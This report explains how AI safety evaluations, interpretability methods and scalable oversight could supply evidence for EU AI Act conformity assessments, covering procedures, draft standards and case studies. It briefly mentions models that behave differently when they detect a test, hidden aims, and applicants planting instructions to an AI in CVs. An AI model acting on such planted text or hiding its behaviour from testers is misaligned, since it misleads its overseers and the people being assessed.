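# Evaluations, interpretability and scalable oversight as evidence of conformity with the EU AI Act

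## What does the EU AI Act require, and what are the three kinds of safety tool?

The AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules take effect in stages until August 2028. It imposes few or no duties on most AI software. But a "high-risk" system, such as software that ranks job applicants, may go on sale only after the company responsible has shown that the system meets requirements meant to protect health, safety and fundamental rights. The Act's term for this process is conformity assessment.

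AI safety researchers have meanwhile developed their own tools for finding out what AI does and keeping it under control. This report covers three kinds: evaluations, which test how a model behaves; interpretability methods, which explain its outputs or inner workings; and scalable oversight, which helps people supervise work they could not check on their own. Whether a company can use the results directly in its conformity assessment depends on what the Act requires and what researchers designed the tools to do.

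### A product-safety law

The Act regulates AI systems much as EU law regulates products such as lifts and toys. Its recital 9, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, ties it to the New Legislative Framework, the common scheme behind EU product rules. Under that scheme, legislators write the requirements in general terms and leave the technical detail to European standards bodies. A product that follows a harmonised standard (one that the European Commission requested and has cited in the EU's Official Journal) is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. The maker assesses the product before selling it, sometimes with an outside body, and puts the CE marking on it. National market surveillance authorities then monitor products on the market and can have faulty ones removed.

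Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act sets out the general requirements for high-risk AI. They cover risk management, data, technical documentation, logging, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The Act does not set a numerical threshold for accuracy.

The law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of *Article 16* lists the responsible company's obligations in order: the conformity assessment, a written EU declaration of conformity, the CE marking, registration, and corrective action where necessary. The company affixes the CE marking itself to declare that the system conforms, so the marking is not the seal of official approval that people often take it for.

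Product law suits goods that are finished when they are sold, and software seldom is. The Act therefore requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", roughly a change that was not foreseen in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. According to the European Commission's *Article 43*, an online copy of the provision with a short summary, a system that keeps learning after sale does not need a new assessment if its maker fixed the changes in advance and documented them.

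### Who is responsible, and for which systems

The Act puts most of this work on the provider. The European Commission's *Article 3*, the definitions page of its online edition of the Act, defines a provider as a person or body that develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name, whether or not anyone pays. A deployer is a person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority, other than for personal purposes. So a software firm that sells a CV-sorting tool is a provider, and a supermarket chain that uses it to sort job applications is a deployer. A chain that built the tool for its own hiring would be both.

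The European Commission's *Article 6* sets out two ways an AI system can be high-risk. The first applies if the system is a safety component of a product covered by the existing EU laws listed in Annex I, or is itself such a product, and the product must undergo third-party assessment. The second covers the sensitive uses listed in Annex III. The Commission's introductory page, *AI Act*, gives AI in robot-assisted surgery as an example of the first, and CV-sorting software, exam scoring, credit scoring and remote biometric identification as examples of the second.

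A provider can conclude that a system listed in Annex III is not high-risk because, for example, it performs only a narrow procedural task or does preparatory work for a human assessment. The provider must document that reasoning before the system goes on sale. A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk.

The European Parliament and Council also narrowed what the Act covers under Annex I through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Software that serves only for convenience, user assistance or performance optimisation does not count as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The regulation also took machinery out of the Act's main regime. The Commission must instead write matching requirements for AI into the EU's machinery law, so the maker of an AI-guided industrial robot will face similar requirements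 under that law.

According to the European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems*, classification begins with the system's intended purpose. The provider decides that purpose, and the instructions for use, technical documentation and sales material all count as statements of it. The same language model can therefore be part of a high-risk system at one company, where it ranks applicants, and part of an almost unregulated system at another, where it suggests recipes.

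For most Annex III systems, the provider carries out the conformity assessment alone, which is called internal control. For some biometric systems and many Annex I products, an independent organisation called a notified body takes part.

The Act treats general-purpose AI models as a separate category. It defines them as models that display significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different systems or applications. The large language models behind chatbots are a familiar example. The definition applies to the model, which is a component, and the chatbot is a system built on it. The Act classes the most advanced of these models as having "systemic risk", meaning a risk specific to their capabilities that could spread widely through the products and services that depend on them.

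The Act defines conformity assessment only for high-risk AI systems, so it does not apply to general-purpose models. Providers of general-purpose models have separate duties, which for the most advanced models include assessing and reducing systemic risks. If another company builds a CV sorter on a general-purpose model, the sorter needs a conformity assessment but the model does not.

### The dates, as amended

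The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems. For AI in Annex I products, the date was 2 August 2027, as shown in *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), a chart by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum. The Digital Omnibus postponed the start to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in Annex I products.

In the recitals of the amending regulation, the European Parliament and Council attribute the delay to late standards and guidance and to the slow creation of national authorities. They argue that starting on time would have raised companies' costs without justification. The standards bodies had by then missed two deadlines, in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an overview that its research service last updated in October 2026. The new dates are fixed, however, so the duties will start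 even if the remaining standards are late again.

The date to use for the amending regulation's adoption is 8 July 2026, as given in the Official Journal. The research service gives 29 May 2026, which may be a slip of one month, since a footnote in the Journal text dates Parliament's position to 16 June and the Council's decision to 29 June. The regulation was published on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July.

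A provider that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a given type and model before the relevant date can keep selling it without a conformity assessment until its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The exemption may not last long for AI that is updated every few months, depending on which updates count as significant changes.

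The timetable for general-purpose models did not change. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms that their providers have had duties since 2 August 2025 and that enforcement began on 2 August 2026. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can now demand information, request access to a model to evaluate it, and impose fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Office prefers to begin with technical discussions and use its formal powers only when these are not enough.

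In December 2026, the Commission can already fine providers of general-purpose models, but providers of high-risk systems do not yet have to complete a conformity assessment. Anyone who wants to know what evidence will satisfy an assessment therefore has to rely mostly on the text of the law, because there is very little practice to learn from.

### Three kinds of safety tool

An evaluation is a test of what an AI model or system does, can do or tends to do. The simplest kind is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with an agreed way of marking the answers. Other kinds include adversarial testing, in which people try to make the system misbehave, and trials with users. To test the CV sorter, for example, a tester could collect 1,000 applications, copy each one, changing only the first name from a man's to a woman's, and count how often the ranking shifts. The result would describe the sorter's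 behaviour on those 2,000 documents, but it may not hold for other applicants. Researchers devised evaluations mainly to measure and compare models' capabilities, and later to find out whether a model could do something dangerous or would be inclined to.

Interpretability methods try to explain why a model produced a particular output and what went on inside it. The Commission's introductory page gives as one reason for the Act that people often cannot find out why an AI system reached a decision, which makes it hard to tell whether a rejected applicant was treated fairly. A simple method is to delete one line of a CV at a time and record how the model's score changes. If deleting a two-year career break raises the score sharply, the break was probably counting against the applicant. More ambitious methods search the numbers a model computes on the way to an answer for patterns that match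 a concept, such as the applicant's sex. Researchers developed these methods mostly to understand and repair models, and some hope to use them to detect a model whose aims differ from what its behaviour suggests.

The third kind, scalable oversight, began with a problem in training. Developers often train a model by having people judge its answers and rewarding the good ones, which works only while people can tell good answers from bad. Scalable oversight covers techniques, many of them AI-assisted, that try to keep human judgement reliable when work becomes too long or too difficult to check directly. Suppose the recruitment tool also summarises applicants' work samples, and one programmer submits 50,000 lines of code, which no recruiter will read. A second AI model could check the summary for mistakes and cite the exact lines that contradict it. The recruiter, or more likely a colleague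 who can program, would then have a dozen passages to check. Scalable oversight is different from the Act's human oversight requirement, which concerns people's ability to understand, monitor and override a high-risk system while it is in use.

Nobody designed these tools to produce legal evidence. A research benchmark usually has no pass mark, and researchers can publish a result about a model without saying which product, version and group of users it applies to. A good test is still informative when used for a purpose its designers didn't intend, but a provider who wants to rely on a published result for a particular system has to show that it applies there.

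A deeper difficulty is that conformity assessments and safety research often address different questions. Under Article 8 of the Act, as given in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 8 Compliance with the Requirements*, high-risk systems must meet the requirements in light of their intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. The assessment therefore concerns whether one system is fit for the job its provider has described. Much safety research instead examines what models in general can do if someone pushes them, or what they are disposed to do when unobserved. A recruiter would learn almost nothing about how fairly a language model ranks nurses from a finding that it can help to write malicious software, and even a careful study of nurses' applications would not reveal that ability.

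The two inquiries overlap somewhat. The Act's concept of "reasonably foreseeable misuse" extends beyond the stated purpose, and if a model behaves differently when it detects a test, every test result in a provider's file becomes less trustworthy. But the Act comes closest to the safety researchers' questions in its rules on general-purpose models with systemic risk, which focus on capabilities, and those rules include no conformity assessment.

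## What must a conformity assessment show, and what counts as evidence?

The Act sets out two procedures for conformity assessment: internal control and assessment by a notified body. The main evidence in both is the technical documentation, the file in which the provider records how it built and tested the system. Neither procedure comes with a list of tests or a minimum score, so the provider has to choose its tests and explain why the results are good enough.

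### Internal control

*Annex VI*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the provider to make three checks under internal control. First, the provider verifies that its quality management system, meaning its policies and procedures for designing, testing and monitoring AI, complies with Article 17. Second, it examines the technical documentation to assess whether the AI system meets the requirements. Third, it verifies that the actual design and development process, and the arrangements for monitoring the system after sale, are consistent with that documentation.

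The maker of a CV sorter could complete all three checks without outside approval. A compliance manager might read the report of a test for sex discrimination, decide the result is acceptable, and confirm that the developers ran the test on the version customers will receive. The firm would then sign the EU declaration of conformity. Only the firm judges its evidence unless a market surveillance authority later asks for the file, in which case the authority can reach a different conclusion.

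### Assessment by a notified body

The other procedure, laid out in the European Commission's *Annex VII*, involves two linked applications.

In one application, the provider submits the documents that describe its quality management system, an explanation of how it keeps that system adequate and effective, a list of the AI systems covered, and the technical documentation for each. The notified body decides whether the quality management system satisfies Article 17 and gives its reasons.

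The other application concerns the AI system itself and contains its technical documentation. The notified body examines this documentation and, where its task requires it, gets full access to the provider's training, validation and testing data sets. It may ask for further evidence or tests. If the provider's tests do not satisfy it, the notified body must carry out adequate tests itself. It can get access to the trained model only as a last resort.

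If the system conforms, the notified body issues a "Union technical documentation assessment certificate", which identifies the system and states the conclusions and any conditions. Otherwise it refuses the certificate and gives detailed reasons. If the system fails because of its training data, the provider must retrain it before applying again, which could be very expensive for a large model. After certification, the notified body audits the provider periodically and may test the system again, and the provider must report planned changes that could affect compliance.

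In both applications, the provider declares that it has not submitted the same application to another notified body. This makes it harder to apply to several bodies at once and use the most lenient assessment.

For technical evidence, the important difference from internal control is that a notified body outside the company can decide that a test was too weak. The body needs the right expertise, and the 2026 amendments, published on EUR-Lex, list codes that define what each body may assess. Separate codes cover the three kinds of biometric system, systems that process images, generative AI, and emerging technologies such as AI agents. A body with the code for conventional image analysis may therefore lack the code needed to assess a product built on a generative model.

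### Which systems take which route

Article 43 requires internal control for all systems in points 2 to 8 of Annex III, according to the European Commission's online copy. These include AI used in hiring, education, credit scoring, policing, migration and the courts. The procedure does not involve a notified body, though the provider may hire an outside auditor for a second opinion.

According to Recital 125 of the Act, the reasons for this choice are that existing certifiers' experience is in product safety and that these systems pose different kinds of risk. An organisation that certifies lifts may not know how to check whether software treats job applicants fairly. The recital presents the arrangement as suitable for an initial phase. The obvious objection is that the company that wants to sell the system also decides whether the evidence is sufficient, including for some of the uses that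 affect people's lives most. The Commission can later move these systems to the notified-body procedure by a delegated act (a legal measure adopted under powers the Act gives it). It would have to consider how well internal control has prevented harm and whether the notified bodies have enough capacity.

Point 1 of Annex III covers biometrics: remote biometric identification, emotion recognition, and biometric categorisation, which sorts people into groups by their physical or behavioural features. The provider of such a system may choose internal control only if it has applied harmonised standards or, where they are available, "common specifications", technical rules that the Commission can adopt as a substitute. The provider must go to a notified body if it has applied a standard only in part, or if neither standards nor specifications exist. If the Commission has published a standard with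 a restriction, the notified body assesses the restricted part.

The rule requires an outside check when there is no full European standard. Without that check, a provider would both choose the criteria and judge whether its system meets them, whereas a full standard at least gives it criteria it did not write. Until the standards are finished, makers of biometric systems should expect to need a notified body.

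Public authorities take over part of this role in a few cases. When police, immigration or asylum authorities, or EU institutions will use the biometric system, a market surveillance authority acts as the notified body. The amended Article 75 makes the AI Office responsible for the outside assessment of certain systems, mainly those a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The Office must pass the work to notified bodies, and the provider pays for it.

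For products under Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices, the provider follows the assessment procedure in the law governing the product, and the AI requirements become part of that assessment.

### The requirements and the evidence that fits them

Articles 9 to 15 set out the substantive requirements that a provider must show it meets. The right-hand column below lists evidence that would fit each requirement, but the Act does not prescribe these items.

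| Article | What the provider must ensure | Evidence that would fit |
|---|---|---|
| 9. Risk management | It identifies, evaluates and reduces risks throughout the system's life, and tests the system before sale | A record of risks and remedies; test results compared with thresholds set in advance |
| 10. Data | Training, validation and testing data are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors | Descriptions of data sets; counts for each group of people; measurements of bias |
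| 11. Technical documentation | A file demonstrates compliance and lets others assess it | The complete Annex IV file |
| 12. Record-keeping | The system logs events automatically | Sample logs; an exercise in reconstructing a past decision from them |
| 13. Transparency | Deployers can interpret the output and use it properly | Instructions with accuracy figures and known limits; tested explanation methods |
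| 14. Human oversight | People can understand, monitor and override the system | Demonstrations of the stop and override functions; trials in which users face wrong outputs |
| 15. Accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity | The system achieves an appropriate level of each and performs consistently | Benchmark results; stress tests; simulated attacks |

The clearest basis for using evaluations as evidence is Article 9(8), which requires testing against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" appropriate to the system's purpose. A metric is the quantity to be measured, and a probabilistic threshold is a pass mark expressed as a rate or likelihood. The provider of the CV sorter might decide in advance that changing an applicant's first name may alter the ranking in at most 1% of cases. Setting the threshold before the test prevents the provider from seeing a result of 4% and then declaring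 5% acceptable, though the provider still chooses the threshold and has to defend it.

Providers must declare accuracy levels and the metrics behind them in the instructions for use, according to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 15*. Customers will therefore see some of the evaluation results and can compare them with their own experience. The text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* also requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks, in cooperation with organisations that specialise in measurement.

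Interpretability methods could provide evidence of conformity with Articles 13 and 14, which require that a deployer can interpret the system's outputs and that an overseer understands what the system can and cannot do. The Act does not mention scalable oversight by name. The nearest requirement is Article 14, under which a provider that used one AI model to help a person check another would need to show that the person really could oversee the result.

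Technical tools can supply measurements, but much of this evidence still requires human judgement. *Article 15*, a guide by the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, separates items that an assessor can answer with yes or no from those that depend on context. Whether the provider has evidence from a penetration test (a simulated break-in) is a yes-or-no question, but whether the accuracy thresholds suit the intended use, or the robustness tests cover all relevant scenarios, depends on context.

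Under the 2026 amendments, a system that fulfils the conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products, counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15. The provider can reuse its Cyber Resilience Act evidence for that part, but this evidence does not show how accurate the system is.

### What goes into the file

Article 11, as amended, requires the technical documentation to demonstrate compliance in "clear and comprehensive form", so unexplained test results are not enough. The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists the minimum contents, and several of its nine points call for the output of technical tools.

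Point 2(g) covers testing most directly. The provider must describe its validation and testing procedures, the data it used, and its metrics for accuracy, robustness, compliance with other requirements and potentially discriminatory impacts. It must also include test logs and all test reports, dated and signed by the people responsible. Because the requirement covers all reports, a provider that ran the same fairness test five times and passed once should not file only the successful one. The signatures also make it possible to ask a named person why the company considered a test adequate.

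Point 3 requires information about the system's capabilities and limitations, including its accuracy for the particular groups of people on whom it will be used. If the CV sorter performs worse on older applicants, for example, an average over all applicants is not enough. Under point 4 the provider must explain why its performance metrics are appropriate for the system. If only 2% of applicants are suitable for a job, a sorter that rejects everyone would be 98% accurate, so accuracy alone would be a poor metric and the provider should state in the file what it measured instead.

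Points 2(e) and 3 both require a description of the technical measures that help deployers interpret the system's outputs, such as a feature that shows recruiters which parts of a CV affected the score. They do not explicitly require proof that recruiters draw the right conclusions from the feature, but a provider that wants to rely on it for human oversight would be wise to test this.

Under point 7, providers that have not used harmonised standards must describe in detail how they met the requirements and list any other standards or specifications they applied. They can therefore include methods from the research literature in the file, but they must supply the explanation that a harmonised standard would otherwise have provided.

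Smaller companies may give the same information on a simplified form, which the Commission must create and notified bodies must accept. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, has also published a guide to the file, the *Technical documentation guideline*, as part of its regulatory sandbox, in which companies develop AI under an authority's supervision.

### Controls and tests

Articles 9 to 15 are too general to test against directly. *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (Siqueira de Cerqueira, Kemell et al., 2026) studies an open-source tool that uses language models to make them more specific. The tool generated 126 requirements under 24 articles and annexes of the Act from three documentation files for a program that ranks CVs. Five AI ethics experts rated a sample of 37 requirements under Articles 9 to 15 for this program and a medical imaging tool. A majority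 found nearly all of them correct, complete, clear and specific to the system. However, three experts considered the imaging tool high-risk under the Act, one considered it prohibited and one could not tell. The output is also only a list of things to do, and a provider needs further evidence to show that it has done them.

*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) also lists ways to check compliance with the Act. The team, from the public research institutes LIST in Luxembourg and RISE in Sweden, grouped the Act's duties under eleven requirements. Seven follow earlier EU ethics guidelines, and the other four are quality management, risk management, technical documentation and record-keeping. The team then divided these eleven into 48 narrower requirements and matched them with 66 checking activities drawn from standards, audit manuals,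 data protection law and scientific papers.

Each activity is either a control or a test. A control concerns procedures and safeguards, such as making someone responsible for approving a release. A test examines how a system behaves under specified conditions. The list also shows whether each activity targets the data, the model, the company's processes, the final product or several of these. The totals below come from counting the labels in the tables.

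| Requirement | Controls | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | 7 | 0 |
| Technical robustness and safety | 2 | 5 |
| Privacy and data governance | 8 | 1 |
| Transparency | 6 | 2 |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | 3 | 2 |
| Societal and environmental well-being | 2 | 1 |
| Accountability | 5 | 0 |
| Quality management | 4 | 0 |
| Risk management | 8 | 1 |
| Technical documentation | 4 | 1 |
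| Record-keeping | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 53 | 13 |

Only thirteen of the activities, about a fifth, are tests. Five of these concern robustness: stress testing, detecting changes in the incoming data, deliberately causing faults, adversarial testing, and checking whether the model's confidence matches its performance. Human oversight has seven controls and no tests. An assessor would confirm, for example, that an operator can take over and that the system keeps tamper-evident logs.

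An assessor who used only this list could therefore approve the oversight of a CV sorter because its override button works, without finding out whether recruiters ever notice a bad ranking and press it. A provider could test this by planting 50 wrong rankings among 1,000 and counting how many the recruiters correct. The Act does not prevent such a trial, and Buscemi and colleagues do not present their list as exhaustive. The imbalance probably reflects the available methods. Engineers have tested software for robustness for decades, whereas the established checks on oversight come largely from auditing.

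The labels "test" and "control" are only a rough guide to what each item involves. The list counts checking whether a company encrypts its data as a test, and assessing whether operators can supervise the system as a control. For several of the "tests", an assessor only has to confirm that someone has done the testing. The list also has no pass marks, so two assessors could use it on the same system and disagree about the result.

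Buscemi and colleagues applied the list to a system under study with the Swedish vehicle maker Scania that monitors a vehicle's internal networks and flags possible cyberattacks. The team reports that baseline versions were tested under simulated heavy traffic and that the system was tested against artificial attacks, including manipulated timing messages. The team also used SHAP, a method that estimates how much each input contributed to an output, to check which features the model relied on. When the system's confidence is low, it alerts a person.

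Many other entries in the case study are still instructions, such as to monitor for changes in network traffic or to provide a detection rate, which the study does not give. Its main evidence for human override is that people can correct the system during development, whereas Article 14 concerns oversight while the system is in use. It is also uncertain how well the case fits the Act, because EU vehicle-approval law is listed in Section B of Annex I, and most of the Act, including Article 43, does not apply directly to safety components of products in that section. The case is useful mainly as an example of how to organise evidence.

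### A trial run with emotion recognition

In the Austrian study *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) assessed software that recognises emotions in faces. The original version was part of RIOT, an art installation in which a film changes according to the viewer's expression. The team rebuilt the model, looked for weaknesses, improved it and assessed it again. They used the Fraunhofer AI Assessment Catalogue, a detailed questionnaire with six dimensions, and covered two of them, reliability and fairness.

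The rebuilt model sorted faces into anger, fear, calm and surprise. It was right in 53.88% of cases, compared with 25% for random guessing. Further testing showed that its average confidence was only about 27%. Its entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible answers, was 1.38. The maximum for four answers is about 1.39, so it gave all four emotions almost equal probability, which the accuracy figures in the documentation had not shown.

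The original data also had no information about the people in the pictures, so the team could not test for fairness. They used software to label the faces by race, gender and age, added another collection of images, and trained a larger model. They also altered images to imitate poor lighting, head coverings and other difficulties.

| Measurement | Result for the improved model |
|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 68.19% (minimum set by the team: 60%) |
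| Average confidence | 78.7% |
| Entropy | 0.53 |
| Accuracy for women and men | 69.78% and 66.22% |
| Accuracy by race | nearly 70% for Caucasian, 67% for Asian and 62% for African-American faces |
| Accuracy for people aged 70 or over | 45.61% |
| Accuracy on blurred images | 54.89% |

Autischer and colleagues concluded that the improved model satisfied the catalogue's criteria for both dimensions. They accepted the poor result for people over 70 because they could not find more data and because elderly people were not the installation's main audience. They noted that this problem would have to be solved before the model was used for other purposes. In a real technical file, the provider would have to disclose the weakness and should warn deployers about it in the instructions for use.

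Some of the reasoning would need more support in a real assessment. The study does not explain why 60% is the right minimum for this purpose, and it calls the racial gap of 7.85 percentage points acceptable without stating a limit. The two accuracy figures come from different sets of images, so they do not measure the improvement exactly. The higher confidence also may not mean the model is more reliable, because a well-calibrated model that is 79% confident should be right about 79% of the time, and this one was right 68% of the time. If the confidence and accuracy figures cover the same predictions, the old model was underconfident and the new one is overconfident, which could mislead a person who relies on the confidence score.

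The fairness test also depended on labels that software had guessed. Real information about ethnic origin would be better, but it is sensitive personal data. The new Article 4a of the Act lets providers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias, if other data would not work and strict safeguards are in place. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. An assessor who wants to repeat the test later may therefore find the results in the file but not the labels used to produce them.

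Autischer and colleagues say that their exercise does not establish legal conformity. The harmonised standards were incomplete, and the catalogue is neither a harmonised standard nor one of the Act's assessment procedures. A provider would also need a quality management system, full technical documentation and a plan for monitoring the system after sale. It would have to check that the use is legal, since the Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools except for medical or safety reasons.

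Even a perfect self-assessment would not have been enough for this system either. Emotion recognition falls under point 1 of Annex III, so a provider that has not applied harmonised standards or common specifications must use a notified body. The team's results could still go into the file that the notified body examines, and the discovery about the model's confidence is a good reason for that body to run its own tests.

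### Medical devices

For medical devices, evidence about AI fits into an older system of assessment. EU medical-device law already requires manufacturers to support their claims with clinical evidence, including data on how a device performs in use. For software that marks suspected tumours on scans, this evidence could be a study of how many tumours it finds and how often it raises a false alarm.

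The AI Act adds its requirements to that assessment. In the recitals of the 2026 amendments, legislators describe the Act as addressing risks specific to AI, including bias, unpredictable behaviour, weak robustness and a lack of transparency. The maker of the tumour software might therefore break down its clinical study results by sex and age, test the software on images from unfamiliar scanners, and check whether radiologists understand its markings. The company can include this work in its existing risk and quality management systems, and one well-designed study could provide evidence under both laws.

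Under the amended Article 43(3), the manufacturer stays on the medical-device route even if Annex III also lists the product's use, as it does for software that prioritises emergency patients. The article also gives the notified body powers from Annex VII to see the data sets, demand more tests, run its own tests and, as a last resort, examine the model. A body that already certifies medical devices can assess the AI requirements for the time being if the authorities have checked that it is sufficiently independent and competent. It must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

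The EU has not yet settled how much evidence produced under medical-device law will count towards conformity with the AI Act. The Commission must publish guidelines on combining the two sets of duties by 1 August 2027. By 2 August 2027, it must also adopt rules specifying where the AI Act's requirements can be limited because product law already gives equivalent protection. The high-risk requirements do not apply to medical devices until August 2028. A certificate that a notified body issues today under medical-device law may rest on good evidence about an AI product, but it does not by itself show that the product meets Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act.

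## Do the European standards say which methods and pass marks to use?

So far, the European standards settle very little about which methods and pass marks to use. The first standard to gain legal effect under the AI Act, in October 2026, concerns how a company organises its work. A draft standard on risk management covers testing but lets each provider decide how much risk is acceptable. Other drafts may eventually specify some measurement methods.

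### From request to citation

A harmonised standard begins with a request from the European Commission. The Commission first requested AI standards on 22 May 2023, about a year before legislators adopted the Act, according to *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, a letter from the European Ombudsman to the Commission's president. The request went to CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are national standards bodies. The Commission later replaced it with a request based on the final text of the Act. The new request covers high-risk systems but not general-purpose models.

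A joint committee of the two organisations, JTC 21, drafts the standards. In a February 2026 reply to the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the European Commission said that seven of its officials attend as observers, five of them from the AI Office unit that deals with regulation and compliance. It said they explain the law to the experts and point out problems early, but have no vote and do not write the text.

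When a draft is ready, the national bodies circulate it for public comment, a stage known as the enquiry. The committee then revises the text, the national bodies vote on it, and CEN and CENELEC publish the standard.

The Commission then checks whether the published standard gives the protection the law requires. It uses a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC, under which a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices and its tests should be reproducible. If the Commission is satisfied, it adopts a decision and cites the standard in the Official Journal.

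Only this citation creates the presumption of conformity. A provider that follows a cited standard can expect an authority to assume that it meets the requirements the standard covers, unless the authority can show otherwise. The presumption does not extend to other requirements. Before the standard is cited, a provider that follows it has to show that doing so satisfies the law.

Standards have to wait for citation because private organisations write them, and citation is the point at which a public institution accepts the text as a way to comply with EU law. In its reply, the Commission treats a standard as part of EU law only from then on. Even afterwards, the European Parliament or a member state can formally object, and the Commission must then decide whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

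### The standards so far

The quality management standard, EN 18286, has completed the whole process. Prickett's *First standard for EU AI Act targets quality management regime* reported that the draft was out for comment and that the standards bodies had announced measures on 30 October 2025 to speed up its publication. The formal vote closed on 11 June 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's catalogue entry, *Artificial intelligence* (2026). According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026), CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July, and the Commission cited it on 14 October through Implementing Decision 2026/2274.

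The other standards are less advanced. Most of the table below comes from *AI Act and Standardization* (Portail Qualité, July 2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards body. The accuracy entry comes from StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a page in an EU-wide directory of standards work. The prefix "prEN" marks a draft European standard.

| Standard | Subject | Related article | Latest status found |
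|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | 17 | Published July 2026; cited October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | 9 | Draft sent out for enquiry, May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | 12 | In development, July 2026 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | 13 | In development, July 2026 |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | 14 | In development, July 2026 |
| prEN 18229-4 | Accuracy | 15 | Draft project, undated |
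| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | 15 | In development, July 2026 |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | 10 | In development, July 2026 |
| prEN 18284 | Quality and governance of data sets | 10 | In development, July 2026 |
| prEN 18285 | Conformity assessment | 43 | In development, July 2026 |

EN 18286 took just under a year from circulated draft to citation in the Official Journal. At the same pace, the risk management standard would be cited around May 2027, about seven months before the high-risk rules start for Annex III systems. That would leave providers little time to set their criteria, run the tests and fix any problems they find, and a difficult enquiry could use up those seven months.

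Each standard of this kind contains an Annex ZA, which matches its clauses to provisions of the law. For EN 18286, CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* names Article 17, on quality management. The standard also covers risk management, human oversight, data quality and cybersecurity, according to the European consumer organisation ANEC in CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). A company's quality system must include procedures for all of these. But a sound procedure for testing accuracy does not make a system accurate, and a provider should rely on the presumption only for the provisions that Annex ZA lists.

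Following EN 18286 does not exempt the maker of a face recognition system from using a notified body. Only standards that cover the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 could do that, and EN 18286 covers Article 17, which is in a different section.

The conformity assessment standard could affect how providers present their evidence. It will set out procedures for both internal control and assessment by a notified body, according to *AI Conformity assessment framework*, a project page from DIN, Germany's standards body. The standard is intended for providers preparing for an assessment.

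### Working without a cited standard

Harmonised standards are voluntary, and the Commission has not yet cited any for most of the requirements that concern test results. For now, providers must use the technical documentation to justify their own methods for these requirements.

Article 41 lets the Commission fill such a gap with common specifications. It may do so if no suitable standard is likely to be cited within a reasonable time and the standards bodies have, for example, delivered late or not dealt adequately with fundamental rights. Following the specifications also gives a presumption of conformity. A provider that departs from them must justify that its own solution is at least equivalent.

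The Commission said in its February 2026 reply that it was not planning any common specifications. It said it might issue guidance instead, and would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. Guidance can help a provider understand what the Commission expects, but following it doesn't create a presumption of conformity.

International standards are another source of methods. The Luxembourg data sheet lists published standards on the robustness of neural networks, treating unwanted bias, and explainability and interpretability. Others in development cover AI testing in general, performance measurement, and evaluation methods for language-processing systems. JTC 21 is also preparing a European standard on evaluation methods for computer vision. A provider could cite such standards to show that it did not invent its test to suit its product.

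An international standard does not automatically fit the Act, however. The Commission examined ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation, and found it unsuitable for Article 17 because its concept of risk and its overall objective differed from the Act's. One possible difference is whose risks a standard covers. The European draft on risk management covers risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, and excludes risks faced by organisations. A recruitment firm, for example, could manage its own risk of bad publicity well and still treat applicants unfairly.

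The Act also contains a few narrow presumptions of conformity. One applies to systems with a certificate under the EU's cybersecurity certification framework. The certificate can support conformity with Article 15's cybersecurity requirements only as far as it covers them. *Qualified Cross-References as a Verification Method* (Fabiano, 2026) describes this presumption as "bounded" and notes that other product laws use the same framework differently.

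### The risk management draft

The draft most relevant to pass marks is prEN 18228, published as CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026). It defines risk by the probability and severity of harm. Under the draft, the provider identifies what could go wrong, estimates each risk, decides whether it is acceptable, introduces safeguards and assesses the remaining risk. After sale, the provider collects information and revises the analysis.

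Testing has its own clause, with separate parts for the test plan, tests in real-world conditions, and monitoring and reporting. A test plan sets in advance what a provider will measure, on which data, and how it will judge the result. For the CV sorter's first-name test, the plan might specify which job categories the applications come from and the largest difference the firm will tolerate.

The draft's definitions affect what belongs in such a plan. The draft defines performance as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose, and the provider has to evaluate performance in the context of use. A high score on a general language benchmark would therefore be weak evidence that the sorter performs well. Foreseeable misuse includes intentional and unintentional misuse by any type of user, so the firm might also need to test what happens when applicants hide instructions to the AI in their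 CVs.

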